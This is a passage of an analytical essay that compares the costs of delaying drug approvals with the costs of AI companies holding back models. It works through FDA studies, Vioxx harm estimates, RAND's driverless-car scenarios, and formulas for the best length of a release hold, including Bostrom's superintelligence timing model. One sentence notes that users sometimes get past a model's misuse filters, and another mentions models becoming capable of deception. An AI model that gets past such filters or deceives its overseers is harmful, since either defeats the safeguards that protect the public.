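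This is good evidence that new drugs had not caused many sudden deaths, but weaker evidence about injuries that take years to appear or that doctors don't connect with the drug. The New Zealand figures end in March 1972, before doctors had recognised the injuries practolol could cause.

A later case was Oraflex, an arthritis drug that the FDA approved quickly, relying partly on foreign data. Gieringer reports that it harmed 61 people in Britain and 11 in the United States before the manufacturer withdrew it in 1982. A longer American delay would probably have spared the 11, but it would also have kept the drug from patients who believed nothing else helped them as much.

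### What an estimate needs

To measure the benefits lost to a delay, researchers need a date when the product could have been available (which gives D in the loss formula), a measured effect per user (v − v0) and a count of users (N). They also need a comparison group to help separate the effect of the delay from everything else that changed.

In Wardell and Lasagna's ideal comparison, researchers would introduce a drug in some randomly chosen communities and withhold it from similar ones. They thought this was technically possible, but nobody had tried it. Comparing the United States with Britain was a reasonable substitute, though the two countries' doctors, companies and health services also differed.

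The dates for measuring a drug's delay can be hard to choose. A launch abroad does not prove that the drug could have reached Americans on the same day, since the company might not yet have applied to the FDA. The FDA also approves drugs for particular uses. Propranolol was available in Britain from 1965 and in the United States from 1968, but the FDA did not approve it for angina until 1973. American doctors could legally prescribe it for angina before then, at some risk if a patient sued. The delay for an angina patient was therefore three or eight years, depending on whether the doctor was willing to prescribe it before that approval.

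Clinical trials are the obvious source for the effect per user, but comparing their average results can understate the loss from delay. Suppose two drugs each help half of all patients. If they help different halves and only the first is available, half of all patients have no drug that works for them until the second is approved, even though the two drugs would have equal average results in a trial.

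A long delay can matter very little if few patients use the drug. Guanoxan, a blood-pressure drug that could damage the liver, was available in Britain from 1964 but not in the United States. It accounts for about seven of Britain's 256 drug-years. Yet Wardell and Lasagna calculated from sales that in 1971 British patients took it for less than 0.25% as many days as they took methyldopa, a common alternative. Salbutamol added fewer drug-years because it had been on sale in Britain for a shorter time, but it had become British specialists' usual choice for asthma.

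## Faster drug review, and how far the comparison reaches AI models

Wardell and Peltzman estimated what patients lost when a law slowed drug approval. In 1992 Congress passed a law to speed it up. Researchers could then study how much patients gained from getting drugs sooner and how many patients the faster reviews harmed.

### Fees in return for deadlines

Congress was worried about the backlog of drug applications and about patients who could have benefited from the waiting drugs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*. The act lets the FDA charge companies fees for their applications, factories and products, and spend the money on reviewing drugs. In return, the agency agreed to decide on priority drugs, which it expects to be much better than existing treatments, within six months, and on standard ones within 12 months, later cut to ten.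 It aims to meet the deadline for 90% of applications, and both approvals and refusals count. Congress has kept renewing the arrangement, most recently through fiscal year 2027, according to the FDA.

GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the FDA had used the fees to employ about 77% more reviewers. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. Approval time can exceed the deadline because it includes repeat reviews and the time companies spend answering the FDA's objections. But for standard drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States, the median rose after 1998, from about 13 months to 20.

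Some of the improvement would have happened without the law, because approval times were already falling by 1.7% a year. The economists Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues calculated that this trend alone would have cut approval times from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 in 2002. They fell to 14.2 instead, so the law accounts for about six of the ten months saved. Crediting the law with all ten would overstate D in the loss formula by more than half.

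### Life-years on both sides

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues then made the full comparison that no AI developer has attempted for a withheld model. Their calculation had four main steps:

1. They estimated what companies gained from selling drugs sooner. Faster approval gives a company more time on the market before its patent expires, and they put the gain at $7 billion to $11 billion.
2. They estimated the consumer surplus from earlier access at $7 billion to $20 billion. The range is wide because it depends on how much of a patented drug's value the company captures in its price.
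3. They converted the total, $14 billion to $31 billion, into years of life. At $100,000 a year, it equals 140,000 to 310,000 life-years.
4. They estimated the harm from nine drugs that had reached the market under the law and were later withdrawn for safety reasons. They charged all of it to the law, as if none of the nine would have been approved otherwise, and got an upper bound of about 56,000 life-years.

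On these figures, the benefits were at least two and a half times the harm. However, the life-years gained are a sum of money divided by $100,000, not a count of how much longer patients lived. The life-years lost come from reports of injuries and deaths.

Those reports were the study's weak point. One of the nine drugs was Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004 and that raised the risk of heart attacks. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues counted Vioxx's victims using a database of cases that patients, doctors and companies had reported to the FDA. The FDA warns that the database can't show how often a side effect occurs, because many cases go unreported. David Graham and colleagues instead used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health provider, to compare patients on Vioxx with patients on similar painkillers, then scaled up the difference to all American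 prescriptions.

| Harm from Vioxx | Reports to the FDA | Graham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks | 8,013 | 88,000 to 140,000 |
| Deaths | 1,349 | about 38,700 to 61,600 |
| Life-years lost, at 16.2 per death | about 22,000 | about 627,000 to 998,000 |

Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, objected that Graham's estimate of deaths came from a model and its assumptions. But if his figures are roughly right, patients lost more life-years to Vioxx alone than they gained from the law. A later reanalysis using his figures found a net loss of $1 billion to $201 billion instead of a net benefit.

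That reanalysis still attributes every Vioxx death to the law. Suppose that without the law the FDA would have approved the drug six months later, and Merck would still have withdrawn it in 2004. The law would then be responsible for about a tenth of the harm, or 63,000 to 100,000 life-years, which is less than the lowest estimate of the benefit. If the withdrawal would also have come six months later, the law only made the same harm happen earlier. But if reviewers would have used the extra months to spot the danger, the law was responsible for all of the harm. We can't determine which of these would have happened by collecting better injury data.

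### Whether faster reviews made drugs less safe

Withdrawal rates vary too much to answer the question. GAO found that 3.10% of drugs approved in the eight years before the law were withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.47% of those approved in the eight years after it. The rate was 1.56% for drugs approved between 1993 and 1996 and 5.34% for those approved between 1997 and 2000. The FDA replied that the eight-year comparison showed no real increase and that a few withdrawals could greatly change the four-year rates.

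Reported side effects give a larger sample. Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, studied drugs approved between 1990 and 2001, adjusting for factors such as how many people used each drug, how novel it was and how old the patients were. The sample covered 310 drugs and 17,797 reported deaths in the first two years after approval, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, the government agency that helped fund the work. A review ten months shorter was associated with 12% more serious reactions and 11% more deaths.

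The average drug had about 57 reported deaths, so an 11% increase amounts to roughly six more per drug. If only 6% of deaths were reported, a rate that reviews have found for some kinds of drugs, the true number of extra deaths would be about 100. A drug that arrived ten months sooner would then have to save about ten lives a month to offset them. Many drugs save fewer, while a few save far more. Olson wrote that any increase in risk must be weighed against the benefits.

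She also found more reactions to drugs that reached the United States soon after their launch abroad. One possible reason is that a longer lag gives doctors elsewhere time to discover a drug's problems, as British doctors did with practolol.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, suspected that the deadlines themselves led to safety problems. In 2008, he, Zucker and Avorn reported that 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline later had serious safety problems, against 3% of other drugs. The FDA pointed out mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted to omitting four or five safety warnings but said that the agency's records had missed others. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs (about 13) and 5% of 226 (about 11). The gap remained but was based on few cases.

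*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis on 337 drugs and confirmed that approvals bunch up before deadlines. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a safety withdrawal were about seven times those of other drugs, and the odds of a new warning of the most serious kind were about three times as high. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that hurried reviewers spend too little time on the label and on plans for managing risks.

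The FDA may also leave its hardest cases until last, which would produce a similar pattern. The comparison covers only harm, so it can't show that patients would have been better off without deadlines, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. It still complicates the argument for fixed release dates that Zhang made about GPT-2, because a developer may skip the final checks to meet a date.

Deadlines also change which errors an agency notices. Normally hardly anyone can see a wrongful delay, but under the 1992 law a missed deadline is easy to see and can cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars in fees. The damage from a poor decision, meanwhile, may take years to appear.

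Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, went much further with a newer scheme, which gave out vouchers for reviews lasting one to two months. *DIA*, published by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports that Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, November 2026) said that the agency had quietly shelved the scheme. The health department maintains that the scheme is continuing, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026), but the FDA has awarded only 22 vouchers, none of them since Makary left in May. At the withdrawal rate GAO found for the law's first eight years, fewer than one drug in a group that size would be withdrawn, so withdrawals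 will be little help in judging whether the reviews were too fast.

### Who decides and who gets hurt

An AI company earns money from a release, so it is less likely than a regulator to overlook the people waiting for one. Unlike the FDA, it also has competitors that can draw those people away. Constantin reports Amodei saying that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biology safeguards as a selling point against it.

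However, a company mainly notices the benefits it can charge for. Innovators keep only a small part of the value they create, and a patient who needs a cloned voice may never be a profitable customer. The difference in incentives doesn't change the loss formula, but it affects how far to trust a company's own estimate of the loss.

Drugs and AI models also differ in whom they harm. Someone who takes a drug gets most of the benefit and bears most of the risk, so their willingness to take it already reflects the known risks to some extent. But the victim of a voice-cloning scam never chose to use the model. Regulators and the public may therefore give such harm more weight and overlook the benefits, while a company that doesn't pay for the harm is tempted to focus on the benefits and discount the harm.

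Economists can still use demand to value the benefits, but they have to correct for users who do harm. A fraudster's willingness to pay $200 a month for a model counts as a large benefit in a demand curve, so an analyst should take fraudsters out of N and count the damage they do among the harms of release.

That damage is harder to measure than the harm from Vioxx. Graham could use pharmacy records to identify who had taken the drug and compare them with similar patients. A developer's logs show who used a hosted model but not whom those users harmed, and published weights leave the developer with no such logs. Complaints about models are as incomplete as reports to the FDA about drugs.

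### Thousands of uses

A company tests a drug on a particular disease, so it usually has a trial that measures the drug's effect and a known group of patients who might benefit. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses and no such trial for most of them, so its benefits are easier to neglect. People with the same disease can organise and lobby, but the accountants, students and chemists who would have gained something from the same model don't know they have anything in common.

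This rules out basing the whole estimate on a single trial. The economists' approach still works, because Philipson, Berndt and colleagues valued earlier access through the market and did not add up trial results drug by drug. For a model that is not yet on sale, a developer could test a sample of uses and weight each by the number of people involved. With invented figures:

| Main use | Share of users | Extra value per user per month | Contribution to the average |
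|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday writing | 60% | $0.50 | $0.30 |
| Programming | 30% | $4 | $1.20 |
| Scientific research | 10% | $40 | $4.00 |
| All uses | 100% | | $5.50 |

The researchers are a tenth of the users but account for nearly three-quarters of the value, so a developer that tested only the most common uses would miss most of the loss. The estimate is therefore much less certain than one for a single-purpose drug, but all of the uncertainty is in one input, v − v0.

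The FDA approves drugs for particular uses. A developer can do something similar by releasing a model for ordinary work while filtering requests about cyberattacks. Users sometimes get past the filters, just as doctors can prescribe a drug for an unapproved use.

### How soon others match a withheld model

When the FDA delays a drug, a patent usually stops other companies from copying it, and any different drug they develop needs the FDA's approval too. When an AI company holds back a model, its rivals remain free to release theirs. The known cases suggest that a substitute can appear quickly:

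| Withheld model | Announced | What matched it | Time after announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | February 2019 | The Brown students' copy, August 2019 | 6 months |
| Voice Engine's cloning | March 2024 | Start-ups already sold voice cloning | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | GLM-5.3, which Anthropic said in October nearly matched it at cyber exploits | About 6 months |

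Three cases are too few to give a typical figure, and the last gap lengthens to about eight months if counted from February, when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in how people saw its lead, though admitting that a rival had nearly caught up did little to help its image.

A substitute reduces the loss only if it arrives before the developer releases its own model. The Brown copy of GPT-2 arrived in time. But Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, long before October, so GLM-5.3 did not shorten the wait for most of Anthropic's customers.

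The substitute must also match the relevant abilities. A model can equal Mythos Preview at exploits and still be worse at research or office work. Suppose a developer holds a model for a year, and a rival model matches it at cyberattacks after six months and at ordinary work after nine. Users lose nine months of benefit, but the hold protects the public from cyberattacks only for the first six. A developer should track the two dates separately and reconsider the hold when the first one arrives.

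Fast imitation makes forgone benefits easier to neglect, because the developer can assume that customers will go elsewhere and because the evidence soon disappears. Wardell had years to compare British and American patients, but researchers may have only a few months to compare people with and without a new model. Imitation also makes the loss smaller, which partly justifies the neglect. In the formula, a good substitute ends D early, and a merely decent one raises v0.

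### Disasters that have not happened yet

A regulator that approves dozens of drugs a year can expect many of its mistakes to average out, although Vioxx shows that one mistake can outweigh years of good decisions even in medicine. Some of the harm people fear from AI, such as an epidemic that someone engineered with a model's help, would affect the whole world at once, so good decisions about other models could not offset it.

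Because of this difference, part of the drug method does not work for AI models. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues could set an upper bound on harm by adding up the injuries from withdrawn drugs. The same calculation for an engineered epidemic would give an upper bound of zero, because no AI model has yet caused one, and zero is plainly too low. Analysts must instead estimate the probability of such an epidemic from tests of what the model can do and from expert judgement.

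The estimate of lost benefits can still show how large the danger would have to be to justify waiting. In the first section's example, a four-month hold cost users $180 million. That hold would be justified if it lowered the probability of a $1 trillion disaster by more than 0.018 percentage points, or about one chance in 5,600. Experts can't reliably tell a risk of one in 5,000 from one in 50,000, so honest people could disagree about the release even with the same figures.

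Catastrophic risks make forgone benefits much easier to neglect, because almost any loss to users looks small compared with a trillion-dollar loss. But a developer has to show that the particular model creates such a risk and that withholding the model would reduce the risk. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of ordinary computer crime, which is common enough that analysts can roughly estimate it from experience.

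## Models of how long to wait

A developer that compares the total benefits lost during a four-month hold with the total harm it prevents can learn whether the hold is better than no hold, but not whether two months would have been better still. To choose a length, it has to make the same comparison for each additional day.

### The waiting rule

A developer should keep waiting as long as another day removes more expected harm than the benefit users lose that day.

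Suppose that releasing a model today carries a probability p0 of a disaster costing H, and that safety work reduces this probability by a proportion k each day. After t days the probability is p0 × e^(−kt). If users lose b for every day they go without the model, the total expected cost of releasing it on day t is:

C(t) = b × t + p0 × e^(−kt) × H

One more day of waiting adds b to the first term and takes k × p0 × e^(−kt) × H off the second. The best day to release, t*, is when the two amounts are equal:

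t* = (1/k) × ln(k × p0 × H / b)

Suppose the starting risk is 5%, a disaster would cost $10 billion and safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each day. The daily loss to users, b, is $1.5 million, which is the $180 million loss from the first section's example spread over 120 days. The expected harm from releasing on the first day is $500 million, so another day of work removes about $5 million of it, more than three times what users lose. The best wait is 100 × ln(3.33), or about 120 days. By then the risk is down to 1.5%, and one more day would remove only $1.5 million of expected harm.

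| Release on day | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Benefit lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | $500 million | $0 | $500 million |
| 60 | 2.7% | $274 million | $90 million | $364 million |
| 120 | 1.5% | $151 million | $180 million | $331 million |
| 240 | 0.45% | $45 million | $360 million | $405 million |
| 360 | 0.14% | $14 million | $540 million | $554 million |

The total changes slowly around the best release day, so a developer that misses it by a month or two loses little. Past about 320 days, though, holding the model gives a worse total than releasing it on the first day would have.

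Because of the logarithm, large disagreements about the harm change the best wait only moderately. Doubling H or halving b adds 69 days. As k increases, the best wait first rises and then falls. In this example, the developer should release at once if safety work removes 0.3% of the risk a day or less, because waiting would lose more in benefits than it would prevent in harm. The best wait is 102 days at 0.5% and 123 days at 0.8%, but it falls to 56 days at 5% because faster work removes most of the risk sooner.

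The formula assumes that enough work would eventually bring the risk close to zero. If 2 of the 5 percentage points of risk will remain whatever the developer does, only the other 3 belong in the formula, and the best wait drops to 69 days.

### When waiting removes no risk

If k is zero, the expected harm is the same whichever day the lab releases the model, but the lost benefit grows with every day of delay. Releasing immediately is therefore better than releasing later, however dangerous the model is.

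It may still be best never to release the model, but that decision requires a separate comparison between the expected harm and everything users would have gained from the model. If a better model would replace it in 180 days, users would lose $270 million, which is less than the $500 million of expected harm, so the developer should withhold it. If it would stay useful for two years, they would lose about $1.1 billion, so the developer should release it today. Waiting four months and then releasing it doesn't make sense in either case.

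Much the same is true of harm that builds up day by day, such as fraud. The developer should release a model if its daily benefit would exceed its daily harm, and withhold it otherwise. A temporary hold makes sense only if that balance is going to change. Anthropic's hold on Mythos Preview meets this condition, since defenders were meant to fix flaws in the meantime.

### How strict a drug trial should be

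Drug regulators face a similar choice, because a larger trial gives better evidence but keeps patients waiting. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) worked out how strict trials should be for 25 of the most lethal diseases in the United States.

The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. That figure takes no account of how ill the patients are. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in the working-paper version, replaced it with whatever figure minimises the expected cost to patients:

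Expected cost = ½ × (N × c1 × α + n × c1) + ½ × (N × c2 × β + n × γ × N × c2)

The first bracket covers a drug that is useless and has side effects. N is the number of people with the disease, c1 is the harm the side effects do to each of them, and α is the chance of approving the drug by mistake. The n patients who take it during the trial suffer the side effects too. The second bracket covers a drug that works. β is the chance of rejecting it by mistake, and c2 is what each patient loses by going without it. The last term is the loss from delay. Each extra patient per group makes the trial longer. With γ at 0.00004, the delay from a trial with 1,000 patients in each group makes people with the disease lose 4% of what they would lose if the regulator rejected the drug. The halves reflect an assumption that the drug is as likely to work as not.

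Montazerhodjat and Lo set c2 to the severity of the disease, measured from 0 to 1. They added a year's deaths from the disease to the years of healthy life that survivors lost to disability, then divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. The same calculation for side effects of medical treatment gave a c1 of 0.07.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Patients per group |
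|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

A patient with pancreatic cancer loses about ten times as much by missing a drug that works as by taking one that doesn't, so the best trial is small and lenient. For prostate cancer, which already has good treatments, the best trial is more than twice as large and stricter than the usual standard. The 2019 version puts the best threshold for the chance of approving an ineffective drug at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

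These percentages depend on rough inputs. The calculation assumes every drug has the same side effects, whether it is a mild tablet or a harsh chemotherapy. If fewer than half of the drugs that reach a trial work, all the thresholds should be stricter. The ranking of diseases is much more reliable than any single number.

Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated what a regulator would have to believe for its current standard to be the best one. With a common trial design, the 2.5% standard would be right for a disease with a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 American patients. None of the 25 diseases resembles this.

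The waiting rule can also be used to work out how much expected harm would justify a given delay. Suppose a developer holds a model for 200 days, and agrees that users lose $1.5 million a day and that its safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each day. It is acting as if the expected harm at the start were about $1.1 billion. If it thinks the expected harm was lower than that, it is waiting too long.

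### Waiting for nearly perfect cars

The best-known estimate of lives lost by delaying an AI system concerns driverless cars. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, asked in 2017 what would happen if regulators kept the cars off the market until they were almost faultless. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of their scenarios:

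| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. The 20-year delay results in 520,000 additional deaths, an average of about 70 a day.

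Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, varying how fast people bought self-driving cars, how fast those cars improved and how safe ordinary cars became. They compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% better than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% better. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the 10% policy saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all conditions, and over 30 years in all of them.

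That result is less surprising given that, under every policy, the cars were already safer than human drivers when they went on sale. Early buyers therefore benefit from the start. The software also improves with the miles it drives, so a regulator that waits for better cars slows their improvement.

Public reaction is harder to model. Kalra warned that one crash could set off a backlash that would "grind the industry to a halt", and thought the right standard was probably between 10% better and nearly perfect. There was also no accepted way to test whether a car was 10% better, which is why Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety officials, called the analysis "deeply speculative", according to Medical Xpress' *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017). Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle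 start-up, though RAND states that neither he nor the company influenced the study.

These assumptions can now be compared with data from real driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had covered more than 270 million miles in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. They were in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. On those measures, Waymo is well ahead of RAND's early scenario and would pass the 75% standard.

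An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety was a little less favourable. It examined about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). That 68% reduction would fail the 75% standard. In Austin, Waymo did worse than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The institute counted every crash that would warrant a police report, including minor ones, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a regulator with a 75% rule would have had to choose which kind of crash to count, and that choice would have determined whether the cars could drive.

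RAND estimated deaths, which none of these figures measure. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. Waymo's cars also drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), whereas RAND's scenarios cover the whole country.

It is too early to judge RAND's assumption that the cars learn from experience. Waymo had 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in one report, then 94% and 95% in later ones, but the latest figure corresponds to about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. One crash more or fewer would account for much of the change.

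RAND's assumption about adoption was its least accurate. In an earlier update, Waymo reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, or around 200 million a year, which is less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive. The company estimated that at that scale its cars prevented one serious-injury crash about every eight days. Delaying the whole service by a day would therefore have led to an average of one-eighth of an additional serious-injury crash, far less harm than RAND's average of 70 deaths a day. The cars are safer than RAND assumed for this date, but they drive so few miles that most of the projected benefit has yet to appear. An AI developer can make the same mistake if it multiplies a good trial result by the number of people who might one day use a model, when it has enough computing power to serve only a few of them this year.

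### Keeping the choice open

Under the waiting rule, a developer knows from the start how fast the risk will fall. In practice, it may learn something during the hold that changes its mind. Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open while learning more, and it is high when one of the options cannot be undone.

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being safe. Publishing its weights would be worth $300 million if it is safe and would do $1 billion of net damage if it is dangerous. Two months of tests would show which it is, but if the model is safe, the delay would lose $50 million in benefits.

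| Choice | If safe (80%) | If dangerous (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | +$300 million | −$1 billion | +$40 million |
| Test, then publish only if safe | +$250 million | $0 | +$200 million |
| Offer a hosted model now and close it if harm appears | +$300 million | −$100 million | +$220 million |

Considered alone, publishing now looks worthwhile because its expected value is $40 million. But testing first is worth $160 million more, which is the option value of the delay. Even if the test missed half of all dangerous models, the expected value would still be $100 million. The third row applies if the developer can shut down the hosted model after $100 million of harm. In that case, releasing it is better than waiting, because the developer can still withdraw it and users get it two months sooner.

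Economists have applied this reasoning to AI as a whole and reached opposite conclusions. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled an economy in which many industries can adopt a technology that makes them more productive but may prove dangerous. An industry that adopts it may be unable to go back, and society learns about the danger over time. The best course in their model is to adopt slowly at first, then faster if nothing goes wrong. They also found that when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly, because a more productive technology offers greater benefits but would also do more damage if industries could not abandon it.

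In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans disputes the idea that knowledge about harm arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. He argues that if regulators learn mainly by watching people use AI, slow adoption also slows learning. Faster adoption is then generally better because it reveals problems sooner, especially if society can reverse the adoption.

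Which of them is right depends on the harm. Gans has the better argument for fraud, because no laboratory test could have revealed how many criminals would use a cloned voice. For engineered epidemics, Acemoglu and Lensman are more persuasive, since learning from experience would be too dangerous and developers can test a model's knowledge of biology without releasing it. Staged release can combine the two approaches, but only if the early stages resemble the later ones. A problem that a full release would cause may never appear with a small version of the model or a group of carefully chosen partners.

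### Superintelligence as the extreme case

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the same kind of calculation to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He compares developing it to risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die of their illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a superintelligence under human control could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

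His simplest model is a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have an average of about 40 years left. If ageing stopped and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, so people could accept any risk below 97%. If a successful launch extended life by only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

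Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Here, b is the number of people who die during the wait rather than an amount of money.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait at a 5% starting risk | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
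| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Consistent with the simple rule, the wait for a 50% starting risk is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace and shorter when it improves very slowly or very fast. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is still about 19%, because another year of research would then save no more lives than ordinary deaths would take that year.

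Discounting the future by 3% a year makes the long lives after a launch less valuable and lengthens some of the waits. With a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, for instance, the best wait rises from eight months to 2.6 years.

Bostrom expects researchers to make the fastest progress just after they have a finished system, since they can then test that system instead of guessing from weaker ones. He therefore favours moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing before using it widely, usually for a few months to a few years. If he is right, a developer planning an ordinary release gains more safety from six weeks with the finished model than from starting to train it six weeks later.

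He also estimates how much safety tests help. In his model a system fails a test with a probability equal to its actual risk, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. Even such weak tests improve the outcome. In one scenario they shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, because developers launch sooner when a system keeps passing. In another they lengthen the wait by just over a year and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. The best plan therefore lets the launch date depend on test results instead of fixing it in advance.

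The strongest objection to Bostrom's model is that he counts only people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived afterwards, and Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that if they count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. People alive now would also disagree about how long to wait, because someone who is 80 and ill has much more to gain from an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old, who has more time to wait.

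Some critics think the calculation is harmful even with these limits stated. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one reader accepted that the calculations might be correct but expected people to quote them as a general argument for speed. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the position abhorrent in present circumstances. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* had reached a similar result before Bostrom, finding that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

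Like Amodei's predictions of cures, the 170,000 deaths a day concern a delay to the whole field, not to one company's model.

### What real delays have bought

All of these models need a value for k, the rate at which waiting reduces the risk. Amodei asked of early proposals for a pause, "what would you do with the extra time?" He writes that there was no good answer in 2023, because AI models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently by themselves. Studying the dangers of advanced AI with them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are capable enough to show what can go wrong, so researchers could now make good use of a delay. His argument implies that k was close to zero in 2023 and no longer is, but he does not say how large it has become.

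Anthropic's figures for open-source software give a crude estimate for one kind of risk. By 22 May, 45 days after the company announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had patched about 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. If all the reports had gone out on the first day, that would be a patching rate of 0.34% a day. With the other numbers from the $10 billion example, the best wait would be about 37 days instead of 120. The true rate could be higher, since many reports went out later, or lower, since the model had found many more flaws that nobody had reported yet. But a developer that kept such a count during a hold could update its estimate every week.

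Forecasters have tried to estimate what Anthropic's latest delays will achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives results from the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI might speed up its own development:

| Measure | Median postponement |
|---|---|
| Start one large training run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model to improve later ones | About 2 weeks for AI that can do all AI research; about 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
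| Wait 60 to 90 days | About 2 months; 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic is making the six-week training delay and has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. Amodei proposes the longest wait as a legal requirement for all leading companies. Delaying a training run has little effect because the company's other research continues. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they would apply to every new model and temporarily keep it from speeding up work on its successor. Lifland calls the estimates very uncertain and thinks the one for the training delay is slightly too low. The figures for the two waiting periods depend on companies keeping to them throughout the period of rapid progress.

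If the six-week delay postponed dangerous AI by only two or three days, its losses would exceed its benefits in the earlier example. At 1% a day, 2.5 extra days of safety work would remove about $12 million of the $500 million in expected harm, while users would lose $63 million if they got the model six weeks late. But the forecasters were estimating how much later dangerous AI would arrive, and Anthropic said it wanted the time to improve its security and alignment. That work could make the next model safer even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later, though nobody has published an estimate of how much safer.

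Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. He calculates that even with six more generations of models before an AI that nobody can stop, and no progress during the waits, the total delay would be only 84 days. He believes Anthropic should stop altogether, whatever its competitors do.

The disagreement is largely about how quickly research can make AI safe. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the United States' lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. On that view, a hold of a few weeks by one company does very little to reduce the largest risks. The case for it has to rest on smaller risks that the company can reduce in that time, such as unpatched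 software or a weak misuse filter.

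## Writing both sides into a release decision

To apply the waiting rule, a developer needs estimates of what users lose each day and how much harm the wait prevents. The large AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe how they decide whether to train or release a model. They could ask for both estimates in these frameworks, but so far they ask mainly about harm.

### Where current frameworks let benefits count

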